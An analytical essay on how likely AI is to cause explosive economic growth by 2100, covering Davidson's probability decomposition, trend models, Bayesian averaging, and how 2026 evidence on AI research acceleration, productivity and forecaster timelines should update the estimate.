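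Another remedy is to ask experts, who can consider events that have never happened. Rennert et al. (2021) did this to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage from one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. They interviewed ten specialists in economic growth, tested them on questions with known answers, and gave more weight to those who judged their own uncertainty well. They then combined the experts' forecasts for rich countries with 2,000 simulated paths from the Müller model. The experts' weight rises steadily from zero in 2030 to 100% in 2200, so it is about 41% in 2100.

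The experts most often named rapid technological progress as the cause of high growth, but the combined forecast still excludes explosive growth. Rennert and colleagues reweighted the model's simulated paths, which can't add a kind of path the model never produced. They also removed paths with average growth above roughly 5% until 2300, because no country had sustained such growth for so long and the experts' 99th percentile was 4.4%. That cut alone would not exclude a boom, because a decade of 30% growth would raise a 2% average over that period only to 2.9%.

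### Davidson's two calculations

Davidson reached a probability by first asking whether sufficiently advanced AI will arrive, then what it would do to growth. The main report puts the chance of such AI arriving in time at more than 30%, and the chance that it then causes explosive growth at more than one third. Multiplying the two gives a more than 10% chance of explosive growth by 2100.

An appendix to the same report gives a probability of about 30% for explosive growth. Here explosive growth means that world output *per person* grows by more than 30% a year for over ten years, starting before 2100. The appendix's benchmark is a "virtual worker", an AI that can do anything a top human worker could do remotely. The deadline for developing this AI is 2080, to leave time for growth to speed up.

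| Step in the appendix | Probability |
|---|---|
| A virtual worker exists by 2080 | 45% |
| AI of this kind tends to cause explosive growth | 80% |
| No unforeseen bottleneck prevents it | 75% |
| **Explosive growth through AI** (the product of the three) | **27%** |
| Explosive growth if no such AI arrives | 2% |
| **Total** (27%, plus 2% of the remaining 55%) | **28%** |

The 45% is a weighted average of three estimates. Cotra's work on when enough computing power will be affordable gets a weight of 0.7, and Davidson reads it as a 50% chance, lower than Cotra's best guess of 70%. The other two estimates get a weight of 0.15 each. They are a survey of AI experts, which Davidson reads as 45%, and Davidson's earlier study of comparable technologies, which gives 15%. Together, these figures give 44%.

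To get the 80%, Davidson starts with 80% confidence in theories that explain growth by new ideas. He raises this to 90% because several other theories also imply explosive growth, then lowers it back to 80% because all of these theories might fail in an economy where machines can replace everyone. The 75% has the least support, since Davidson says he did very little research on bottlenecks.

The two results differ mainly because the first calculation multiplies minimum values and the second multiplies best guesses. The chance of sufficient AI rises from 30% in the first calculation to 45% in the appendix, and the chance of explosive growth given such AI rises from a third to 60%, so the product rises from 10% to 27%. The two figures are compatible, and Davidson is willing to defend the claim of "more than 10%" more firmly.

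The 30% is much less firm. Davidson writes that on a different day it might have been as low as 15% or as high as 60%. Breaking the question into steps also affected the answer. Multiplying 80% by 75% gives a 60% chance of explosive growth given such AI, but Davidson would have said about 75% if asked directly. Davidson also told a reader that the estimates assume civilisation doesn't collapse for any reason. If collapse has a 10% chance and would prevent explosive growth, 28% becomes about 25%.

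Of the steps, the arrival of AI has the widest range of estimates. Davidson's study of comparable technologies, used alone, would give about an 11% chance of explosive growth, while Cotra's highest estimate, a 90% chance of such AI by 2080, would give 54%. A later simulation based on Davidson's beliefs, *Monte Carlo analysis*, gives an 89% chance that AI automates the whole economy before 2100. Replacing the 45% with this figure would also give about 54%, though automation completed in the late 2090s would leave little time for a boom to begin.

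Davidson splits the remaining probability among three outcomes, of which a slowdown is the most likely. A lesser boom, in which growth per person exceeds 5% for more than 20 years, has about an 8% chance. Growth has a 25% chance of staying near its recent pace and a 40% chance of averaging less than 1.5% a year.

### Keeping the acceleration but starting from today's growth

Roodman's model predicts faster growth for two reasons: growth has tended to rise as the economy gets larger, and recent growth has been below the model's curve. The model treats this shortfall as bad luck that should end at once. Davidson calculates that the second reason alone raises the model's median growth rate for 2019 to 7.1%. But the shortfall has lasted for decades, so its cause will probably continue for a while.

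Davidson's growth multiplier model keeps the first reason and drops the second. It works in these steps:

1. Divide history into periods in which world output grew by the same factor, 1.6 in the preferred version.
2. Work out the average growth rate in each period.
3. Divide each rate by the one before it. The result is a growth multiplier, so a rise from 2% to 3% gives 1.5.
4. Pick one of these past multipliers at random, with recent ones more likely to come up, and multiply the latest growth rate by it. This is the growth rate for the next period.
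5. Work out how long the next period lasts at that rate, then repeat.

Historically, the growth rate has risen by about 40% on average each time output doubled. If it did so every time, starting from 3% in 2019, growth would be 4.2% after one doubling, 5.9% after two and 32% after seven. Those seven doublings would take about 76 years, until 2095, and the first alone would take 23. With the same pattern of acceleration but a starting rate of 7.1%, growth would pass 30% by about 2048, nearly half a century earlier.

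| Chance that explosive growth has begun | Roodman's model | Growth multiplier model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2034 | 2036 |
| 50% | 2043 | 2093 |
| 70% | 2050 | 2200 |
| 90% | 2065 | Never |

Starting from the actual growth rate delays the median by about 40 years, to 2084, and giving recent data more weight delays it by roughly another ten. The early dates hardly change, because a few large multipliers in a row can still produce a rapid take-off. But there is now a 15% chance that explosive growth never comes, which is practically impossible in Roodman's model.

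Davidson tested how much the median depends on the settings and the data. In the preferred version, an observation from 1820 counts about half as much as one from 2000.

| Version of the growth multiplier model | Median date |
|---|---|
| Preferred version | 2093 |
| All periods count equally | 2084 |
| 1820 counts a quarter as much as 2000 | 2130 |
| 1820 counts an eighth as much as 2000 | 2173 |
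| Periods in which output doubles | 2075 |
| Only data since 1300 | 2089 |
| Only data since 1600 | 2117 |
| Only data since 1800 | 2302 |
| Only data before 1600 | 2166 |

Dropping all data before 1300 moves the median date of an explosion by only four years, but the result depends heavily on including the industrial revolution. Without the centuries before 1800, or without those after 1600, the median moves to the next century or later. Roodman's own model behaves similarly, with a median of 2213 from data since 1800 and 2951 from data before 1600. Growth rose both before and after the industrial revolution, but not fast enough for either model to make an explosion by 2100 more likely than not.

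The choice to measure changes in growth as ratios matters even more. Davidson notes that using differences instead would greatly delay explosive growth. Growth has risen by about three percentage points over some fifteen doublings of output since 5000 BCE, or 0.2 points per doubling. If growth kept rising at that rate, it would still be below 4% in 2100. The use of ratios follows from the theory that a larger economy produces proportionally faster progress, so someone who doubts the theory has little reason to accept the model's dates.

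Davidson doesn't take the exact dates seriously. He thinks the truth probably lies between the two models, because a shortfall in growth should neither vanish at once nor last forever. A model between them would give a median earlier than 2093. But neither model accounts for the fall in birth rates that broke the link between output and population. The multiplier model is most useful for showing that someone can accept the whole history of acceleration and still expect ordinary growth for most of this century.

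### What follows from not knowing

Davidson also argues that even people who trust none of these models can't rule out another large rise in growth, because growth has risen enormously before and nobody fully understands why. Ruling it out requires rejecting every theory that makes it plausible, which is hard to do without understanding what causes growth. Davidson doesn't think 120 years of steady growth are enough to rule it out.

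This is a good reply to anyone who calls explosive growth impossible, but it leaves the probability open. Someone who doesn't rule out explosive growth could give it a 0.1% chance or a 50% chance.

Rules for turning ignorance into numbers don't help much, because they give very different answers. One of the best known, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance of an event that has not happened in any trial so far. After *n* years without a jump in growth, the chance of at least one in the next *m* years is

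m / (n + m + 1)

With 150 years of steady growth behind us and 74 years left until 2100, the probability of a jump in growth by then comes to 33%. Counting two jumps in twelve thousand years gave about 1%. The estimates differ only because they count different things, and ignorance gives us no basis for choosing between them. Both also cover jumps of any size, including a lasting rise in growth from 3% to 6%, which would be historic but not explosive.

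In Davidson's estimate, the argument from ignorance adds about one percentage point to the total probability of explosive growth. This is because the appendix gives explosive growth without advanced AI a probability of 2%. Davidson considers 5% or 10% reasonable too, and 10% would add five and a half points. The 2% is low because Davidson mostly trusts the theory that growth accelerated as the population rose. On that theory, growth can't accelerate again without something that multiplies the number of minds, such as AI or the emulation of human brains on computers.

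Ignorance puts a rough lower limit on the probability of very fast growth. Suppose someone is 90% sure that growth will stay steady and has no idea what happens otherwise. Using Laplace's 33% for the remaining 10% gives a total of about 3%, while using 1% gives 0.1%. Both are far above the probability that a model like Müller's implies.

### A worked example of model averaging

Bayesian model averaging is a more systematic way to combine models. It gives each model a prior weight, which is how plausible the model seemed before the evidence in question. It then multiplies each weight by the model's likelihood, which is how probable the model made that evidence, and rescales the results so that the new weights add up to 1.

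The numbers below are invented. The evidence is the steady growth of recent decades. Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, so the model that best fits this evidence gets a likelihood of 1.

| Model | Prior weight | Likelihood of recent growth | Product | New weight | Chance of explosion by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 3% | 1 |
| Step-change | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 22% | 0.15 |
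| Steady growth | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 75% | 0 |

The products add up to 0.67, and dividing by that total gives the new weights. The probability of explosive growth is then

(0.02 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.50 × 0) / 0.67 = 0.063

or about 6%. Before taking recent growth into account, it was 24.5%. Slightly more than half of the 6% comes from the step-change model, because the hyperbolic one has lost most of its weight.

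The next table changes one input at a time. When a prior weight changes, the other two keep their proportions.

| Input (starting value) | Lower value | Result | Higher value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior weight of hyperbolic model (0.2) | 0.1 | 4.8% | 0.4 | 10.8% |
| Prior weight of step-change model (0.3) | 0.15 | 5.0% | 0.6 | 9.4% |
| Prior weight of steady model (0.5) | 0.25 | 12.6% | 0.75 | 2.5% |
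| Likelihood under hyperbolic model (0.1) | 0.01 | 3.8% | 1 | 26% |
| Likelihood under step-change model (0.5) | 0.25 | 5.3% | 1 | 7.9% |
| Chance of explosion if hyperbolic (1) | 0.5 | 4.9% | – | – |
| Chance of explosion if step-change (0.15) | 0.01 | 3.2% | 0.33 | 10.4% |
| Chance of explosion if steady (0) | – | – | 0.1 | 13.8% |

The likelihood under the hyperbolic model has the largest effect in the table, although it also has the widest range. It measures how well the model fits recent growth, so it depends on which version of the model is used. Roodman's version predicted poorly for several decades in a row. Growth in those decades would be much less surprising under the growth multiplier model, but that model also gives only about a 50% chance of explosion by 2100. With a likelihood of 0.5 and a chance of 0.5, the average rises from 6.3% to 9.7%. The average rises even though this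 version is less confident of an explosion, because recent growth counts less against it.

The total is most sensitive to the steady model's chance of explosion, because that model holds three quarters of the weight. Each percentage point added to that chance adds three quarters of a point to the total, while a point added to the step-change model's chance adds less than a quarter of a point. The zero in the last row rests on the assumption that if growth has been steady, nothing, including AI, can make it explode by 2100.

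That assumption is hard to defend. According to semi-endogenous theory, growth should be roughly steady while people do the research and might accelerate once machines take over. Recent growth therefore fits "steady for ever" and "steady until AI replaces workers" about equally well. Suppose half of the steady model's prior weight goes to the second hypothesis. If semi-endogenous theory is right, Davidson's 45% chance of sufficient AI and 75% chance of no bottleneck imply a 34% chance of explosion. The average is then 19%, three times the original result, even though the evidence hasn't changed.

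### Counting the same evidence twice

The trend-based estimate of 6% and the AI-based estimate of 28% mostly describe the same event, so it is wrong to add them, which gives 34%, or to treat them as independent routes to explosive growth, which gives 32%. Davidson trusts the old pattern of acceleration to continue only if AI can replace human workers. On that view, hyperbolic growth would resume only if advanced AI had arrived, and the 28% already includes that future. Only routes that don't involve AI can be added, and the appendix has already added about one percentage point for those.

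The two estimates also rely on the same history. The 80% in the appendix rests partly on how well idea-based theories explain growth over thousands of years. Someone who accepts it and then raises the total because Roodman's curve fits those same years is counting the same evidence twice. That history can count once, as a reason to think that AI would cause explosive growth. If the long record were worthless as evidence and the 80% fell to, say, 60%, the total would drop from 28% to about 21%.

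Doubts can also be counted twice. The 34% in the last example leaves out the 80% because the model's prior weight already allows for the theory being wrong. Similarly, someone who gives the hyperbola a prior weight of only 0.2 *because* growth has been steady since 1960 has already used that fact. Multiplying by a likelihood of 0.1 for the same fact would wrongly give 6% instead of 24.5%.

If we treat the two estimates as imperfect answers to the same question, averaging them is more reasonable than adding them. Equal weights give 17%. But an average doesn't remove the overlap between the estimates, and it keeps the trend estimate's assumption that steady growth can't end in an explosion. It is usually better to build one calculation that starts with the probability that the AI arrives, and to decide which evidence applies at each step.

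The same problem arises with published forecasts. Averaging Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2100, about 80%, with Davidson's 30% would count Cotra's work twice, because it already has 70% of the weight in Davidson's estimate of when AI will arrive. Rennert and colleagues faced a milder version of this when they combined a statistical model with experts' forecasts. They didn't show the experts the model's results beforehand, which kept the experts from simply repeating them. But they gave the experts historical growth data, so the steady growth of the twentieth century still influenced the combined forecast twice.

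## How should evidence about AI progress change the estimate?

The chance of explosive growth through AI is the product of two probabilities. The arrival probability is the chance that someone develops, in time, AI that can replace most human labour. The response probability is the chance that explosive growth follows if they do. Most news about AI is far more relevant to one of these than to the other.

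### Updating one probability at a time

Suppose the arrival probability is 0.3 and the response probability is 0.2, which gives a 6% chance of explosive growth. If AI then improves faster than expected and the arrival probability rises to 0.8, that chance rises to 16%, as long as the response probability stays the same. News about capabilities alone can't raise it above 20%, which is what it would be if the AI were certain to arrive.

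| Response probability | Total if arrival is 0.3 | If arrival is 0.8 | If arrival is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.5% | 4% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 16% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 18% | 48% | 60% |

The top row is close to the view of the economists in the Karger survey, who gave US growth above 10% a 5% chance even if AI progress was rapid. The bottom row uses the 60% from Davidson's appendix. The same news raises the total by 2.5 points in the top row and 30 points in the bottom row.

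Davidson also keeps the two questions separate. He asks whether economics gives a good reason to dismiss Cotra's forecasts of transformative AI, and finds that it doesn't. Cotra combines the questions by defining transformative AI in terms of growth. If AI did everyone's job while growth stayed at 4%, transformative AI would not have arrived by that definition.

The 20% ceiling applies only if the news carries no information about how the economy would respond, and some news about AI capabilities does. If AI arrives in 2035, the economy has 65 years to respond before 2100, compared with ten if AI arrives in 2090. News that AI is likely to arrive decades earlier should therefore also raise the probability of a response a little. So should news that AI is cheap to run or can do physical work.

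Evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Raising the probability that the AI arrives from 0.3 (odds of 3 to 7) to 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) therefore takes evidence that is about nine times as likely if the AI is coming as if it isn't.

### What AI could do by late 2026

AI has improved fastest in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 an AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI has also settled hundreds of other questions, including some that leading researchers had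 worked on for decades.

These results are strong evidence that AI can solve hard problems when the answer is easy to check, but weaker evidence that it can do jobs in which nobody can quickly tell good work from bad. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters less for AI research, where companies mainly want methods that work and can test whether they do.

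The argument from mathematics to the whole economy therefore has two steps. AI that can prove theorems may soon be able to do AI research, and AI that does AI research may soon learn to do everything else. The second step is much less certain. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says he has argued for a year and a half that models' lack of basic learning abilities makes them less productive. He thinks people who expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all office work have a naive idea of what automating a job involves.

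AI's share of research work is more direct evidence for the first step. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its Claude models led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 worth a day to over $7,000 during the summer. Patel cites both figures, but they measure how much the companies use AI, not how much faster their research goes.

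Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes an attempt to measure how fast Anthropic's AI was improving. A small team from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

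The estimate is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also can't check much of it because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

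Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the result already meets Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But one measurement of the pace isn't enough to tell whether it will compound. That depends on how fast software ideas get harder to find, and the estimates for software are close to the borderline between compounding and not compounding.

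METR's finding is also weak evidence about the response probability, because automated research is one way growth could accelerate. But a company improving its own software is a favourable case, because it can test an idea on a computer in hours or days, while a drug trial takes years.

Growth in computing capacity affects both the probability that AI will become able to do most jobs and the probability that very fast economic growth would follow. Developers use the added capacity to train better models. Once AI can do most jobs, capacity also determines how many digital workers there are. If capacity doubled every year, a million digital workers would become about a billion in ten years. Until AI can do most jobs, however, more computing is poor evidence of faster economic growth. Nordhaus (2017) calculates in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* that the cost of a standard computation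 fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, yet US productivity growth was much slower after 1970 than in the 1950s.

### Spending on AI and gains from using it

A new data centre adds to GDP when a company builds it, even if nobody puts it to good use afterwards. The effect on growth comes from the increase in spending. Halperin put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at about 1% of US GDP. If that share rose to 2% within a year, growth that year would be up to one percentage point higher, minus whatever was spent on imported chips. If the share then stayed at 2%, it would add nothing more to growth.

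The gains that matter for the response probability come from using AI, and they appear as more output per hour in the firms that use it. Heavy spending on AI mostly reflects what investors expect. It provides some evidence about arrival, because the companies doing the spending know a lot about the technology, but very little evidence about what the rest of the economy will do with it.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that US output per hour grew by about 2.7% in 2025, against an average of 1.4% over the past decade, and suggested that the economy was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase" (Fortune, 2026). His estimate followed a revision that cut the number of jobs added that year from 584,000 to 181,000, which meant that fewer workers than previously thought had produced the same output.

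Two things weaken this reading. Fortune's February report put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 3.7%, but the official figure is now 0.2%, which lowers output at the end of the year by almost 1%. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the think tank CSIS, also finds that output growth had barely changed from its 2013–2019 pace, while growth in hours worked had slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year. That slowdown is as large as the whole rise in productivity growth on Brynjolfsson's figures. New technology could explain slower growth in hours, but so could firms shedding workers they had kept on through a downturn. Capital growth also slowed, which fits the technological explanation badly.

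AI use was probably too light to explain the rise. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, reprinted from The Economist, reports that about 36% of people used generative AI by the end of 2025, but only 13% of working-age adults used it every day. The share of work hours involving it rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025. If AI made those hours 35% more productive, the gain assumed in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, the increase in use would add a little over half a percentage point to output per hour, less than half of the 1.3-point rise.

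Weak productivity growth wouldn't have been much evidence against a strong response either. These figures describe an economy in which AI isn't used in about 94% of working hours, so they can't show how an economy would grow if AI did most of the work.

### Nordhaus's seven tests

William Nordhaus, one of the economists behind the 2018 survey of growth experts, proposed a more systematic way to look for signs of a take-off in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He defines a singularity as a point after which improvements in computing and AI make growth rise rapidly. The 2017 version of the paper sets the threshold at growth of 20% a year.

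Nordhaus's theory, like the argument about bottlenecks, depends on the elasticity of substitution. Growth accelerates only if computers and software can easily replace other inputs (an elasticity above 1). One of his seven tests concerns what people buy, and the other six concern how firms produce it.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result in the 2017 version |
|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards products whose prices fall fast | Negative. Shifts in spending slow growth by about 0.1 points a year |
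| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous. The elasticity is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative. It averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive. It has risen by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative. The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Computers, software and similar assets become a larger share of capital | Positive, but over a century from the threshold |
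| Official figures miss fast productivity growth | Negative. Industries outside information technology show no general surge |

Nordhaus still concluded in 2021 that the singularity is not near, but he wrote that his tests can give early warning. A simulation in the 2017 version of the paper gives some idea of how early. It holds the number of workers constant, improves capital by 10% a year and sets the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor at 1.25. Growth passes 20% a year once capital receives 80% of income. If the recent trend continues, the United States would reach that share in about 2100, give or take 20 years.

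In this model the warning lasts for decades. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25, the ratio of capital's income to labour's grows a fifth as fast as quality-adjusted capital per worker. When that capital per worker grows by 15% a year, the ratio grows by 3% a year. For capital's share of income to rise from 40% to 80%, the ratio has to grow sixfold, which takes about 60 years at that rate.

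But the warning is long only if substitution is gradual. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, which looks much like the others until 2028, growth reaches 15% in 2030 with capital's share at only about 55%. Someone waiting for that share to reach 80% would miss the boom entirely, and watching growth itself would give them about two years' notice. The elasticity is a poor warning for a similar reason, because researchers estimate it from decades of data on machines that needed people to run them, and the estimate would change only after AI had begun replacing those people.

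*Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows little agreement on what to conclude from the tests. One contributor would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50% on economic evidence of this kind. Another guesses that Nordhaus would not put it above 10%. The discussion also includes the complaint, which seems right, that the tests use a small amount of fairly short-run data and strong assumptions about what technological change would look like. The tests also don't show whether growth is ordinary because labour-replacing AI hasn't arrived or because the economy isn't responding to it.

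Brynjolfsson, Phil Trammell and Connacher Murphy now run a later version at Stanford and update it monthly. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has twelve indicators, including three of Nordhaus's tests and added measures such as electricity generation. It drops his tests for substitution and missing productivity because current data are hard to get. It also drops the ratio of capital to output because the ratio could move in either direction. It might rise if companies build a lot of capital before it produces much, but it should fall once machines run the economy and each unit of capital produces more.

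The tracker compares each indicator with simulations of what would have happened if its trend had gone flat in 2010. A value above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and one above 95% as strong evidence.

| Grade, July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; computing equipment's share of equipment; software's share of software and research; electricity generation |
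| Neutral | Output growth; total factor productivity growth; labour productivity growth; energy use; two measures of how much of an industry's costs ends up as capital income |

The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation. Six of the twelve indicators are above the 80% line, whereas about two or three would be expected there by chance if nothing unusual were happening. However, the indicators tend to move together, and the two strong ones continue trends that began before 2019. Those two score highly because the method tests whether a trend has continued since 2010, not whether it has sped up.

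All three growth measures are graded neutral. The six positive grades are for investment, electricity, interest rates and the division of income. These would also move if companies were spending heavily on AI that never raised output much. Real interest rates were neutral in the June edition and became mild evidence a month later, but government borrowing could also explain that change.

### How forecasters have moved

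Many AI forecasters moved their dates forward in 2026, some by years within a few months. Almost all of these changes are to estimates of when advanced AI will arrive.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Patel, November | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
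| Erdil, November | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June | AI that beats top professionals at office work | Median of 2050 |

Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Progress in mathematics was an important reason for shortening that estimate, as was the argument that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is good at. The new forecast is therefore only as reliable as the assumption that progress on problems with checkable answers will extend to other problems.

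Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, changed their forecasts because of METR's report. They all now think that, unless developers deliberately slow down, AI will probably reach the milestone they call superhuman AI researcher in 2027. At that milestone, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. In August, their forecasts had hardly changed, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, then gave the milestone only a 50% chance before 2029.

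The estimate changed so much because their model had done badly. They take METR's figures to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, and even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Keeping only the runs that match the speed-up gave a median of February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. A model that has just failed is a weak basis for predicting a date a few months away. METR's range is also wide enough that the true speed-up could be nearer 1.3, in which case the model was roughly right.

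Ege Erdil, who led the work on GATE, is more cautious about dates. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's milestone is the closest of the four to the arrival probability, because full automation includes physical work.

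A forecaster who expects AI later can still assign a higher probability to explosive growth. Someone who combines Erdil's median of 2040 with the response probability of about one half that Erdil and Besiroglu gave in 2023 would get a much higher total than an economist who accepts Patel's dates and keeps a response probability of 5%. The Karger survey found that economists disagree mostly about what AI would do to growth, and none of the new dates is evidence about that effect.

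The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives the latest date. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such AI exists before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and the experts give a 25% chance that it happens before 2039 and a 75% chance that it happens before 2065.

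These dates assume that the AI arrives this century. Multiplying by 80%, the chance that it does, gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Replacing the 45% for a virtual worker in Davidson's appendix with 60% would raise the chance of explosive growth through AI from 27% to 36%. That probably overstates the change, since AI that costs five times as much as a person would replace few people until it got cheaper.

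The panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's results, and some of its forecasts were already too low. It expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a person about 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate, but a model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

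That record is a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but not to raise the response probability, because people who expected ordinary growth over the same 18 months were right. Earlier dates also affect near-term forecasts much more than long-term ones. Moving the median arrival date from 2050 to 2030 greatly changes a forecast of growth by 2040, but someone who was already 80% sure that AI would arrive by 2100 can raise that probability by at most 20 percentage points.

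### What to look for by the early 2030s

If no AI matches the best experts in every field by 2031, Patel and Lifland's group will have been wrong, but Erdil and the panel could still be right. An earlier test is Erdil's forecast that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Only fairly extreme growth figures would separate the views. Moll and Imas's baseline is already 4% or 5%, so a year of 5% growth wouldn't count against their view. The table starts from an arrival probability of 0.8 and a response probability of 0.2, which multiply to 16%, and gives rough judgements of how much each observation might change these probabilities.

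| Observation by about 2032 | Arrival | Response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI still needs close supervision in most office jobs | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10% |
| AI does most office jobs for less than people cost | 0.95 | 0.2 | 19% |
| Robots also do most physical jobs cheaply | About 1 | 0.33 | 33% |
| Data-centre spending doubles as a share of GDP, with no change in productivity elsewhere | 0.8 | 0.2 | 16% |
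| Productivity outside the computing industry grows by 4% a year for three years | 0.95 | 0.43 | 41% |
| World growth averages over 6% for three years, without a slump beforehand | 0.95 | 0.6 | 57% |

The rows overlap, so nobody should apply them one after another. Growth of 6%, for example, would almost certainly involve fast productivity growth.

The last row assumes that three years of 6% growth by then has a 30% chance if explosive growth would follow the AI, and a 5% chance if it wouldn't. Seeing such growth would triple the response probability from 0.2 to 0.6, because it is six times as likely in the first case. Not seeing it would lower the probability only to 0.16, because its absence has a 70% chance in the first case and a 95% chance in the second. Ordinary growth is weaker evidence than fast growth because most people on both sides expect ordinary growth for the next few years.

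The hardest case to judge would be very capable AI with growth still at 3% or 4%. Suppose AI that can replace most labour clearly exists, so the arrival probability is 1 and the total starts at 20%. If explosive growth is coming, adoption lags determine how long growth stays in its usual range first. The next table assumes that growth is then equally likely to leave that range at any time up to a maximum lag, and that it stays in the range if explosive growth is not coming.

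| Years of ordinary growth since the AI arrived | Longest lag 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 17% | 18% | 19% |
| 5 | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| 10 | 0% | 11% | 16% |

If the lag can be at most 20 years, five years of ordinary growth only bring the probability back down from 20% to 16%, where it was before the AI arrived. Electricity took 38 years to overtake steam, and if the lag could be that long, even a decade of 3% growth would leave the probability at about 16%. Anyone who expects AI to spread within a few years should lower the estimate much faster if growth stays ordinary. Besiroglu argues that a general AI needs less reorganisation than earlier machines did. That would make explosive growth more likely, but it also means that each year without explosive growth is stronger evidence against the argument.

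Results from the firms that adopt AI first could answer the question sooner than national figures. If companies that had handed most of their work to AI were producing several times as much per dollar of cost, ordinary GDP growth would mainly mean that other firms hadn't caught up yet. But if even those companies were producing only 10% or 20% more per dollar, slow adoption couldn't explain the missing growth, and the response probability should fall well below the figures in the table.
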